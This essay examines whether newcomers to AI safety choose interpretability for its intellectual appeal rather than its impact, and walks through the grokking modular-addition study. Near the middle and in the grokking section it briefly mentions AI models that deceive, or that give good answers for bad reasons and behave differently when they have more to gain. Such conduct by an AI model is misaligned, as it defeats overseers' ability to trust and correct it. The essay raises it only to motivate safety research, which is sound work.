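# Does interpretability draw newcomers to AI safety by its intellectual appeal rather than its impact?

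## What is the complaint, and what must be true for it to hold?

Interpretability is research that uses the internal numbers of a neural network to explain what the network does. It is a branch of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. For several years, many newcomers to AI safety have chosen interpretability as their first research area, and some researchers think too many do. They argue that newcomers choose it because it is a beautiful puzzle, and that more important safety work has too few talented people as a result. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about fifty junior researchers, shares this worry.

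### Networks, and the people who look inside them

A neural network is a very large calculation. It uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that stay the same from one use to the next. When a user types a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, using simple arithmetic to produce an answer. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt.

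Engineers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They take a flexible general design, feed it a piece of text, adjust the weights so that its next guess would be slightly closer to that text, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nanda explained these basics in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and compared the process to evolution, where many small changes also produce something intricate that no one designed. Engineers can therefore print out every weight and still not know what any of them mean.

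Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network's internals mean. Those in the mechanistic branch, or "mech interp", try to reverse engineer a network into algorithms that a person can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

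A method called activation patching shows what this work is like. A researcher asks a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks the same about Babe Ruth. The researcher then reruns the Babe Ruth question, but overwrites the activations in one chunk of the network with those from the Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that chunk was carrying the fact. Nanda gave this example, which his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, included in a written summary of the episode, to show an advantage over neuroscience, where nobody can rerun a human brain under identical conditions with one part changed.

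Wiblin estimates that interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. The talent it draws away would otherwise go to other areas of AI safety. AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against them. Scalable oversight researchers study how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Others build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a bad trait so that researchers can study it under controlled conditions. Outside technical research, governance covers regulation, standards, and the evidence that regulators need.

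Many newcomers reach these subjects through a training programme, which may be a course, bootcamp or mentored fellowship that prepares people for safety research. ARENA is built around coding exercises, and anyone can also work through its tutorials alone. MATS is a fellowship whose applicants pick a mentor from a list. Those who get in spend a couple of months in Berkeley working full time on a research project and meet their mentor weekly. Nanda says this is often enough for people new to the field to get a paper into a leading conference within three or four months. The participants he has met include professors, software engineers and people from quantitative finance.

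### Nerd-sniping

The complaint's central term, "nerd sniping", comes from Randall Munroe's 2007 xkcd webcomic of that name. In it, a man tells a friend that a certain type of brain drops everything else when shown an interesting problem. He waits until a physicist is halfway across the road, then holds up a sign asking for the resistance between two marked points on an infinite grid of one-ohm resistors. The physicist stops to think, and a truck hits him. The man treats this as a game, scoring two points for a physicist and three for a mathematician.

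In his xkcd caption to the drawing, Munroe recalls finding the puzzle in a Google aptitude test, after which he and a professor filled a blackboard without making progress. The exact answer is 4/π − 1/2 ohms, or about 0.773, according to explain xkcd's *356*, a fan-written commentary on the strip, but the ordinary rules for combining resistors aren't enough to find it. The commentary also suggests that a real event may have inspired the strip. The mathematician John Conway heard Donald Coxeter pose a problem in a Cambridge lecture and left thinking about it. He stopped in the middle of a road when the solution came to him, and a truck hit him. He limped back to tell Coxeter the answer, which became a joint paper.

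AI safety researchers use "nerd-snipe" to mean capturing a technically minded person's attention with a problem so interesting that they drop what they were doing. Conway's case shows why this accusation is awkward to answer. His problem was worth solving, and the solution was real mathematics, but the damage came from the truck. So a defender of interpretability does not refute the charge by showing that the puzzles are deep, or even that solving them does some good. But the accuser has to identify what the newcomer should have been attending to instead, and show that the newcomer was in a position where ignoring it could do harm.

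### Two critics with different complaints

The most quoted version of the complaint is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, August 2023). Its author, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who posts under his first name, taught AI safety courses and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. The post examines twenty theories of impact that Nanda had compiled. A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research would reduce the risks from AI. Segerie disagreed with most of them. The best use he could find for interpretability was outreach, and he put a question mark after even that.

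He asked under that heading whether interpretability serves as a "honeypot for junior researchers". He wrote that it is very successful at recruiting new technical people, "but then they would probably be better off doing something else ...". He made an exception for anyone with a strong comparative advantage in the subject, but did not estimate how many recruits that covers. He also thought the number of people working on interpretability should probably not be zero.

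In the same passage, Segerie praises interpretability as a highly engaging introduction to AI research and says he uses it in his own classes, where he already had ten hours of material. In a later review of the post, he admitted with some shame that he puts the interpretability week early in his seminar to nerd-snipe the students. He found that even a rough introduction to the subject engaged them more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. In the original post, he also admitted that he had steered too many people towards interpretability. These experiences make him a better witness to the subject's appeal than an outsider would be, but he can't learn from students' engagement in class what they go on to work on, or what they would have done otherwise.

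Nanda gave his version two years later, when Wiblin asked why enthusiasm for the field ran ahead of its achievements. He answered that the fundamental problem with building the field is that "mech interp is an enormous nerd snipe". He said people hear that confusing alien brains are reshaping the world and that nobody understands them, and then hear of a field that promises clarity. He called this a romantic vision and said it had won him over too. He thought the effect was partly good, because many people now doing mech interp would otherwise not be doing safety work at all, and partly bad, because a bias towards one field systematically misallocates people and effort.

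When Wiblin later asked for career advice, Nanda said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect mech interp to be oversubscribed, again because it is a bit of a nerd snipe, and that a person who feels indifferent between areas should probably choose a more neglected one. Wiblin's summary of the episode puts this under a heading that calls mech interp "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". That is a fair gloss, but Nanda's own words were more guarded. His claim that a current fraction was too high was about the share of the field devoted to ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to understand a network almost completely. He moved his own team from that to more practical work, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He also wants more talented people in every part of AI safety, including mech interp.

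Nanda had used the phrase some years earlier to warn readers off one area of interpretability, the finer details of work on toy models, which are networks small enough to study exhaustively. He found that work very cool but doubted that it would carry over to real systems. By 2025 he was using the phrase to describe the appeal of the whole field.

Segerie and Nanda make somewhat different complaints. Segerie doubts that interpretability does much for safety in any of the ways usually proposed. Nanda thinks it helps a good deal, but that so many newcomers choose it that one more person would do more good elsewhere. Evidence that interpretability is useful would therefore count heavily against Segerie's complaint but hardly at all against Nanda's.

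### The five claims

Spelled out, the complaint about newcomers consists of five claims:

1. Many newcomers choose interpretability.
2. They choose it because of its intellectual appeal.
3. One more newcomer in interpretability reduces the risks from AI less than one more newcomer in some other area of safety.
4. Without interpretability, these people would have gone into those other areas.
5. They could have judged all this when they made their choice.

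The claim about numbers is the easiest to check. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one ARENA course in 2023 were on interpretability. If such figures were unusual, or if newcomers had since moved to other topics, interpretability could not be depriving the rest of the field of researchers.

The complaint holds only if intrinsic interest, the wish to do the work for its own sake, tips newcomers' decision to choose interpretability. The number of people in the field does not prove this. People also choose a subject because it has good tutorials, because they can start on a free computer, or because its researchers write about it well, and Nanda mentions all three. If these were the main reasons, there might still be too many people in interpretability, but the fault would lie with the other areas. The remedy would then be to write better tutorials for AI control,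 and telling newcomers to distrust their own fascination would achieve little.

The comparison of value is about what the next person would add, which can differ from what the field is worth as a whole. In a young area, the first few researchers take the most promising problems. After that, as Nanda points out, growth runs into other limits, since teams can expand only so fast and experienced people can mentor only so many. Interpretability could therefore be the most valuable branch of AI safety and still be a poor choice for the next newcomer. Even if it has disappointed its founders, it could be a good choice if the alternatives are worse or have no room. An argument based only on interpretability's failures is incomplete, because it doesn't assess the alternatives.

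The complaint also depends on what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Interpretability may recruit people who would not have worked on AI safety, or displace people who would have done other safety work, and only displacement harms the other areas. Suppose its appeal brings in sixty people, of whom twenty would have worked on AI control and forty would have stayed in finance or software, and that a person in AI control does twice as much good as one in interpretability. Displacing the twenty then loses as much value as twenty interpretability researchers contribute, while the forty recruits add twice that. With these invented numbers, the appeal is a net gain even if the critics are right about the appeal and about relative value. If forty were displaced and twenty recruited, it would be a net loss. Segerie's honeypot passage leaves open whether people are mostly recruited or displaced.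 He grants that interpretability recruits people very successfully and wants the recruits to move on afterward, so he treats the appeal as an asset and objects only to their staying.

The last claim separates a mistake from bad luck. Suppose experts can see, looking back, that a student who started on interpretability in 2022 would have done more good elsewhere. If the student could not have known this in 2022, nobody could have followed the advice to "choose by impact, not by interest". People would still be misallocated, and mentors or training programme organisers might be able to correct that by changing what they offer. But the usual complaint, that newcomers let a pretty problem distract them from what they had reason to think more important, would be false.

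The complaint holds only if all five claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole complaint only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The claims can also be true to different degrees for different people. Appeal may be decisive for only some newcomers, and displacement may be common among people already committed to AI safety but rare among physicists who had never heard of it. A critic can therefore be right about a particular group but wrong about newcomers in general.

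Those who defend the newcomers make two main replies. The first is that interest sustains a research career, so how much people contribute to a field depends on how much it interests them. Nanda believes he would be much less effective outside interpretability, because he finds its problems pretty and thrives on quick feedback. The second is that newcomers judge impact too poorly to be guided by it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo's answer to Charbel-Raphaël strengthens this argument. Ngo objected to too much backchaining, or choosing work by reasoning backwards from the outcome one wants, because the uses of a breakthrough are very hard to imagine before it happens, though he conceded that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

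## Why is reverse engineering a neural network so appealing?

The easiest way to see why interpretability fascinates people is to follow one of its puzzles through to the solution. For example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small network that had learned a kind of arithmetic got its answers.

### A network that learns late

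The arithmetic is addition on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again after twelve. The researchers used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest to test it.

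The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. Training made 40,000 passes, called epochs, through the same 3,800 sums. At every step, training also shrank all the weights slightly, a technique called weight decay, so a weight stayed large only if it kept helping the network fit the sums.

The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't seen, because it had memorised its answers. Nothing visibly changed for thousands of epochs. Then, at around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%, although it had received no new data. Researchers at OpenAI had reported this late jump in 2022 and named it grokking. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, recorded in August 2023, Nanda repeated a story that the researchers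 found it only because someone left a failed run going over a weekend, though he doesn't know whether the story is true.

Networks often memorise and often generalise, but they don't usually memorise for a long time and then start to generalise. Nanda thought this mystery was ideal for mechanistic interpretability, because the networks were tiny and the tasks were clean.

### The algorithm inside

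A clock is a circle, so a number on it can stand for an amount of turning. On a clock with p positions, the number a becomes a turn of a/p of the full circle. To add two numbers, make one turn and then the other. If the total goes past a full circle, it wraps round by itself, which is exactly what clock arithmetic requires. The trained network worked this way, in three steps:

1. A lookup table turns each input number into the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
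2. The middle of the network multiplies these coordinates together and combines the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result back by c's angle and take the cosine of whatever turn is left. The cosine is largest, at 1, when nothing is left.

The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

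cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

All three steps together give each candidate answer this score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle between 0 and p.

A clock with seven positions is small enough to work by hand. Take k = 1 and the question 3 + 5. The answer should be 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Each position is 51.4 degrees from the next, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or about 0.62. The second gives (0.43 × −0.22) + (−0.90 × −0.97), or about 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The seven candidates then score as follows:

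| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer leads by 0.38. On a clock with 113 positions, the lead almost disappears, because adjacent positions are only 3.2 degrees apart and the right answer's two neighbours score 0.998. To turn such a small lead into a confident answer, the network would have to multiply it by a very large number, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

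A higher frequency does not solve this by itself. At k = 14, the neighbours of the right answer are 45 degrees away and score only 0.71, but a candidate eight positions off is 8 × 14 = 112 steps round a circle of 113. That is almost back at the start, so it scores 0.998. The same candidate scores −0.99 at k = 35. Different wrong answers score almost 1 at each frequency, while the right answer scores 1 at all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than about 2.6.

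### How the researchers checked it

Neat explanations of neural networks are often wrong, so the researchers tested this one. They first examined how the lookup table represented the numbers, using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were present to any real extent, and the rest of the network used five of them.

They then tested the explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's output. The results matched the explanation: removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, and removing any other did not. When they deleted everything except the five, the network's loss, a measure of its error on the task, fell by 70%, so it worked better with only the part they could explain. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a pattern built from a single frequency, but the other 79 did not fit it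 as well.

The explanation also let the researchers watch the algorithm form. They went back to copies of the network saved earlier in training and deleted the five frequencies from its answers to the training questions. This should make the network fail if it uses rotations, but have little effect if it answers from memory.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the deletion made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it did increasing harm, even though performance on both the training and the test questions looked flat. The network was gradually switching from memorising answers to computing them with rotations, but leftover memorised answers still spoiled its performance on new questions. Those leftovers disappeared suddenly, between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the test results jumped.

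Nanda told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the paper had not rigorously explained why the clean-up was so abrupt. Other researchers have since worked on the theory. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one later account, in which grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. That account correctly predicted some new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network reverts to memorising.

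### Where the appeal comes from

Much machine learning research ends in a comparison of scores, but this project explained a mechanism that nobody had designed into the network, and the researchers could test the explanation by removing parts of the network. Nanda told The Inside View that what first excited him about the field was that you could look inside networks "and there are answers". *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives a more sober reason to value such explanations. Chris Olah led the work that Nanda joined at Anthropic, and Nanda credits him with founding the field. Olah warns that people who start from a plausible guess about a large network can easily find false support for it. For example, someone who searches an image network for a dog-head detector may seem to find one a layer too early, because a snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. If a circuit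 is small enough, a claim about what it does becomes a mathematical question.

The algorithm is also elegant. The network learned to use trigonometry without being given any, which is surprising, but Filan remarked that the method makes a lot of sense once you see it. Nanda agreed, but said it had taken him a week and a half of staring at the weights, and another week or two of refining. The algorithm also has links to representation theory, a branch of mathematics that studies symmetry. Nanda points out that the network only had to memorise the values of its waves at 113 points, so some of the wonder people feel on hearing that it "discovered trigonometry" is misplaced. He is impressed instead that training led the network to use those waves.

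The work is also quick. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public reproduction with the same clock size and number of epochs, takes about 21 minutes on one modest graphics processor, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. A researcher can then test an idea on all 12,769 questions the network could face. A student can find out by lunch whether a hunch from that morning was wrong, which isn't possible when the answer takes weeks of computing.

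Finally, one person can finish a project like this and have a visible result. Tom Lieberum found the simplified network and first noticed the repeating patterns inside it, but Nanda reverse engineered the algorithm and devised the main measurements. Nanda was working independently, having left Anthropic a few months earlier, and he announced the work in a blog post, *Interlude*, as his first set of interesting results. The full write-up, Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), made the LessWrong forum's selection of the best posts of its year. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, later gave Nanda and colleagues an oral presentation and a "top 25%" label. Nanda's first tweet was about the result, and a year later it was still his most popular.

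Nanda had already spent a year on internships at three research organisations, where he says nothing really clicked. He felt surer of himself at Anthropic, where Olah told him he had made a real contribution. But he dates his clearest sense of wanting to do this work to the grokking result, because he owned that research and could not credit it to someone else. So part of the appeal for him was discovering that he was good at the work, which is different from finding the puzzle beautiful. Newcomers who mainly want a project they can finish before an application deadline are also drawn by something other than the puzzle.

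The puzzle kept attracting people after Nanda had solved it. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes how he and Régis Schiavi replicated the result after a group at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, had worked through most of the ARENA course. The replication was an optional track, and they found it harder than the rest. In August 2023, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* commented on how many people had looked into the problem over the previous 18 months. Theorists also worked on it. *Why Do You Grok?*, for example, offers a mathematical explanation of grokking on the same task.

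A newcomer who thinks the investigation took only cleverness and a few weeks will overestimate how easy it is to repeat. Nanda says in the paper's acknowledgements that it would never have happened without mentorship from Olah and others at Anthropic.

### What the practitioners say

Leading researchers in the field are open about enjoying it. In February 2023, Filan asked Nanda on AXRP what the point of mechanistic interpretability was. Nanda first answered that "it's just really fun", and added that this carried quite a lot of weight for him. He then said he also thought it important, because people may soon need to tell a well-intentioned system from a deceptive one. Later he described the work as part mathematics, part natural science and part programming, a mixture he hadn't found elsewhere in machine learning. He expected it to suit some people who would do badly in other areas of safety,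 and to be wrong for others.

Olah goes further in *Interpretability Dreams*. In a section called "Beauty and Curiosity", he writes that the goal is safety but that "something deeply beautiful" lies hidden inside neural networks. He thinks this would make the research worthwhile even if safety were less pressing. Like Nanda, he compares training to evolution, and he calls the beauty it produces biological.

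If research would be worth doing in a world without the danger, then enthusiasm for it is little evidence of how much it reduces the danger. Enthusiasm can still be a good guide, though. In the same section, Olah argues that researchers in such a young field should follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty. He expects this to produce more of the insights the field needs than working backward from safety goals would, because the field first needs to understand better what is there. One pretty result can't settle this argument about how discoveries happen, but the grokking project fits it. Nanda began with a mystery he thought he could solve and had no particular safety tool in mind.

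Elsewhere in the essay, Olah comes close to deciding a question of method by taste. He considers handing interpretability over to AI systems, and compares the idea to the four colour theorem, a famous result whose computer proof no human can follow. Many mathematicians find that proof ugly, and he admits that some of his colleagues feel the same about automated interpretability. He also gives a safety reason for caution, that people would be trusting one AI system to audit another. Still, he says his team will gladly embrace automation if it turns out to be the best path. The safety reason is a good one, but the aesthetic one comes first in the essay and also favours caution. When both reasons support the same conclusion, even the researcher may find it hard to tell which one persuaded them.

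### Beautiful theories and messy models

A few months after the paper appeared, Nanda told The Inside View that many people come to AI safety through theoretical arguments and then continue in the same style. He said they play with toy models and form beautiful but false hypotheses about real ones. Some write detailed research proposals with no step for checking the idea on the language models they care about. He called this a crucial mistake, because real models are "messy and ugly and cursed".

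Nanda doesn't exempt himself. He had mentored a project that extended the rotation algorithm from clock arithmetic to other mathematical structures, such as the ways of shuffling five objects. The new explanation was, if anything, more elegant than the original, because it involved the symmetries of a four-dimensional tetrahedron. By the time of the interview, other researchers had published a rebuttal. Nanda hadn't read it properly yet, but he said his team might have misunderstood the algorithm completely. The networks were tiny and the task was pure mathematics, so people can be misled by a theory they find beautiful even in a toy setting.

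But researchers can learn real lessons from simple models. Working with others at Anthropic, Nanda had found "induction heads" in networks of only two layers. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. The team then took the step Nanda accuses others of skipping and looked for induction heads in larger language models, finding them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in a model with 70 billion.

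*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks, although they have found it in networks other than transformers. Nanda wondered whether language models do ordinary addition with something like his rotations. He had some suggestive evidence from a toy network, but he had not shown that they do. In February 2023 he told AXRP that his interests had mostly shifted away from models so unlike language models.

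### From 113 numbers to a large model

The result matters to safety mainly as a proof of concept. Many machine learning researchers believed that a network's weights were too tangled for anyone to read. In this case, researchers worked out a network's method, which nobody knew beforehand, in enough detail to predict what would happen when they removed parts of it. The result also showed that a change can build up inside a network long before it shows in the network's behaviour. This matters to safety because developers want to know that a dangerous ability is forming before it appears.

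The method can't yet give such a warning. The researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew which five frequencies to look for in the earlier copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says this is still the typical procedure, and that researchers have demonstrated it most completely in the controlled setting of grokking. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict from their measurements when the jump will come. Nanda did try a rough forecast. Using data up to epoch 8,000, he predicted the jump at epoch 11,000, and he recalls that it came at about 10,500. But the forecast worked only when he used data from all of training, including the part he was trying to predict, to choose what to measure.

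Size is an obvious obstacle. The researchers needed a great deal of manual work to explain one circuit doing one task, and a large model contains many circuits doing much harder things. A large model's neurons also tend to help represent several unrelated features at once, a problem that sparse autoencoders, a later tool, are meant to solve. And while the researchers could test all 12,769 of their sums, nobody can test a language model on every possible input.

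The researchers already knew how to add hours on a clock, so they could tell whether the network was right and only had to find out how it worked. With a large model, the worry is that it may give good answers for bad reasons and behave differently when it has more to gain. Olah writes that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover untested situations. He thinks a complete list of a model's features might one day support such a claim, but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

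## Do newcomers choose it for its appeal, or for other reasons?

The grokking project shows how interpretability can attract someone through its intellectual appeal. But newcomers also need a tutorial, a mentor and a computer, and many want some prospect of a job. If interpretability offers more of these than other areas do, many newcomers could choose it even if they don't find it especially beautiful.

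### The numbers from 2023

In an August 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie collected what he had seen of newcomers' first choices. In the ARENA course that ended that June, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's AI safety hackathons on interpretability drew 3.12 times as many people as its hackathons on other topics, such as safety benchmarks. At the end of the three most recent ML4Good bootcamps at the time, run by EffiSciences, the students were all initially interested in interpretability. Segerie also noted that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and that people who tried hard and failed to get in were losing motivation.

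Chance alone is unlikely to explain the ARENA result. If each of the 16 projects had an even chance of being about interpretability, 14 or more would be about it in only about one course in 480. But that calculation assumes the projects were chosen independently, and the participants had taken the same course from the same teachers and could hear what the others were planning.

Apart's ratio is more informative in one respect, because people sign up for a hackathon before taking part. It still depends on how well Apart advertised each event, who was speaking, and which other events were included in the comparison. The ML4Good students had already taken the bootcamp when Segerie noticed their interest, and he had been steering people towards the subject himself. All three figures also describe people who had already found an AI safety event. Segerie was less confident that interpretability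 was over-represented among senior researchers.

### Has the pattern lasted?

The later figures are less complete. In its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS reported that 52% of its scholars' presentations featured interpretability. A year later, for its winter 2025 programme, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research and made more room for control, oversight and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists topics including interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity.

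ARENA now also divides its teaching among several topics. In spring 2025, participants spent one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), one on evaluating language models and a last week on their final projects. ARENA used the same timetable in autumn 2025 and summer 2026. The timetable only shows what ARENA taught, though, and many participants may still have chosen interpretability for their projects.

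Interpretability's share of places has probably fallen, at least at MATS, but newcomers may want those places as much as before. In July 2025, after the MATS rebalancing, Nanda still told people to expect interpretability to be oversubscribed. For the winter 2025 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a combined 223 fellows, so MATS had considerable choice over which subjects to favour. Its figures therefore reflect its own decisions as well as newcomers' wishes, and the claim that many newcomers choose interpretability is better supported for 2023 than for 2026.

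### Why a high share does not reveal a motive

The 14 projects of June 2023 don't show whether participants chose interpretability for its appeal. They could easily have chosen it because they found it fascinating, or because it had the clearest exercises and the friendliest guest speakers, even if they found it no more interesting than anything else.

Showing that appeal tips the decision would require knowing what newcomers would choose if interpretability were duller but otherwise the same. No natural experiment has tested this, but Segerie describes an episode that bears on it indirectly. He organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, where a model relies on a pattern in its training data that only happens to go with the right answer. Interpretability seems well suited to this problem, and he strongly nudged participants to use it, but nobody did.

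Interpretability was therefore popular as a topic, but no one at these two events chose to use it as a tool. That fits the idea that people enjoy the subject more than they expect to get results from it. But hackathon participants have little time and use whatever works fastest, and Segerie himself calls the evidence a bit weak.

### Teachers, tutorials and cheap computing

The organiser of the June 2023 ARENA round replied to Segerie in the comments that the final projects were meant to give participants engineering skills and practice at working in a group, not to turn them into safety researchers. The original plan did not push for projects related to safety. According to the organiser, many participants gravitated to interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work in it. It also seemed a good way to get a feel for safety research while improving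 as an engineer.

The organiser compared this with a bootcamp at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. As the organiser remembered it, every final project on Redwood's suggested list was either about mechanistic interpretability or not about safety. A participant who wanted a safety project from the list therefore had to choose interpretability. If many newcomers chose from lists like that, their choice of projects would depend more on the suggested options than on what fascinated them.

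ARENA also asked participants how the course had changed their views. Some left with a higher opinion of mechanistic interpretability and others with a lower one, while their opinion of technical safety research as a whole rose much more uniformly. All but two of the projects were on interpretability, so some of the people whose opinion of it fell had probably just finished a project in it. People can choose a project for practice without finding the subject especially appealing.

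This reply explains much of the ARENA figure, but appeal could still explain some of it. The organiser's own explanation includes "interesting work". The organiser had also done other alignment research, which hadn't made much of an impression, before running the course and then joining Nanda's MATS stream. Trying several areas and staying with the one that finally makes an impression is a fairly clear case of choosing by appeal. The organiser also conceded that the latest course might have focused too much on interpretability.

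Another commenter thought a few organisations and individuals were steering newcomers simply because they ran the programmes everybody heard about and applied to. The commenter knew promising university students who had put a lot of effort into mechanistic interpretability out of deference to these people, and had seen something similar at retreats, where attendees gave too much weight to the invited speakers' opinions. These students might have become just as keen on AI control if its researchers had reached them first.

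In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda gives two practical reasons why newcomers choose interpretability, besides the nerd snipe. People have put more effort into teaching materials for it than for newer areas, such as AI control and model organisms. It is also very easy to start without much computing power and outside any established lab. He suggests that someone struggling to get into any area of safety might learn some interpretability for the technical skills, so some beginners may never have intended to stay.

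Interpretability's low computing requirements can explain only part of the pattern. They give it an advantage over experiments that involve training large models, but governance research and theoretical work need even less computing, and newcomers did not enter those fields in large numbers.

Tutorials are a better explanation, though written material alone may not get people very far. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a programme with Saturday sessions that teaches ARENA's curriculum, estimated on average that they would have had only a 41.8% chance of finishing the curriculum independently. Nine of the 19 who answered put their chances at 30% or lower. These are guesses about a path they did not take, and people who sign up for a structured course probably need one more than most. Still, if the guesses are roughly right, a new area will need regular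 sessions with other learners, as well as a good website, to compete for newcomers.

Interpretability's appeal may also have drawn newcomers indirectly, by inspiring a few enthusiasts to write excellent tutorials. Wiblin lists Nanda's guides among the field's better educational resources, and Nanda finds the subject beautiful. Newcomers may then have chosen interpretability because these tutorials gave them somewhere to start, even if the subject itself held no special appeal for them.

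### Reusing a mathematics degree

Segerie's account of his own path suggests another practical reason, which is that some newcomers want to use skills they already have. He recalls that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, asked himself how he could "recycle" it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". He doesn't mention being drawn by its intellectual appeal.

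The people who choose fellows may strengthen this tendency. According to an analysis of MATS admissions, interpretability streams weigh mathematics heavily when ranking applicants, while control and oversight streams look more for software engineering and soft skills. A mathematician who applies to both is therefore more likely to get an offer from interpretability, whatever their interests.

A mathematician's skills are hard to separate from a mathematician's tastes, because the training that makes someone good at the work may also have taught them to enjoy it. Nanda says that he has a mathematics background and really likes complex, elegant ideas, and that many others in the field share this aesthetic. Segerie's story supports part of the complaint, since he did not compare the likely impact of different areas before he chose, but it gives less support to the idea that beauty distracted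 him.

### Do newcomers see a better option?

In the discussion under Charbel-Raphaël's post, Richard Ngo offered a more charitable explanation, that so many people work on interpretability mainly because they don't see equally promising alternatives. If he is right, they are already trying to choose by impact, and the complaint's second claim is false for most of them.

Segerie answered that he had listed plenty of alternatives, including benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, technical work to support regulation, and training models to withstand inputs designed to fool them. Ngo replied that Segerie had named these directions without really arguing that they were valuable. Segerie had written in the post that he would not argue much for the alternatives, and he agreed that he had yet to make the positive case for governance and coordination work. A newcomer in 2023 could therefore find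 Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might help, while even interpretability's leading critic had not yet written a full case for working on something else.

However, Ngo was describing everyone who works on interpretability, and his explanation suits experienced researchers better than beginners, because a person has to look for alternatives before concluding that none is promising. Nanda warns that it is very easy to learn only about mechanistic interpretability, conclude that it is amazing, and never think about any other area. Such a student would also report seeing nothing else as promising, but only because they had studied nothing else.

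Interpretability is also unusually easy to explain. Segerie quotes Raymond D's remark that it gives people a non-technical story about how alignment affects their lives and how researchers can make progress, and that no other approach does this nearly as well. Anyone can see why it might help to look inside a machine that nobody understands, while the case for a particular method of scalable oversight takes much longer to make. So a beginner could sincerely believe that interpretability has the most impact because its theory of impact is the only one they have fully understood.

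### Money, status and imitation

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, posted by a writer called plex in October 2024, attributes interpretability's popularity to commercial incentives. Plex compares it to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and explains that spending by noting that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, plex argues, AI companies have a reason to favour interpretability, because people who can see inside a model can find its inefficiencies and build a better product.

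The money could influence newcomers in two ways, plex suggests. First, many training programmes prepare people for jobs with large salaries and prestige, which plex calls a flawed stand-in for reducing the risk. Second, people naturally copy those who are visibly doing well, and interpretability researchers look wealthy and confident and belong to a growing group. By contrast, in plex's description, recruits to the older school of alignment research hear that the problem is hard, that nobody knows what they are doing, and that a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics lies ahead.

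The commercial half of the argument does not easily explain why newcomers would choose interpretability in particular. Plex groups interpretability with "obedience" research, which trains models to do what people ask, and points out that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast without obedience research. That makes obedience research the more obviously profitable field, so newcomers motivated by money should prefer it. The post also has no data on newcomers' choices.

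Its point about imitation is more plausible, and it matches what the commenter saw among university students. Imitation could also explain why people kept taking the same route into the field after the first of them had done well. But people first need someone worth copying, so imitation explains how interpretability's popularity spread better than why it became popular in the first place.

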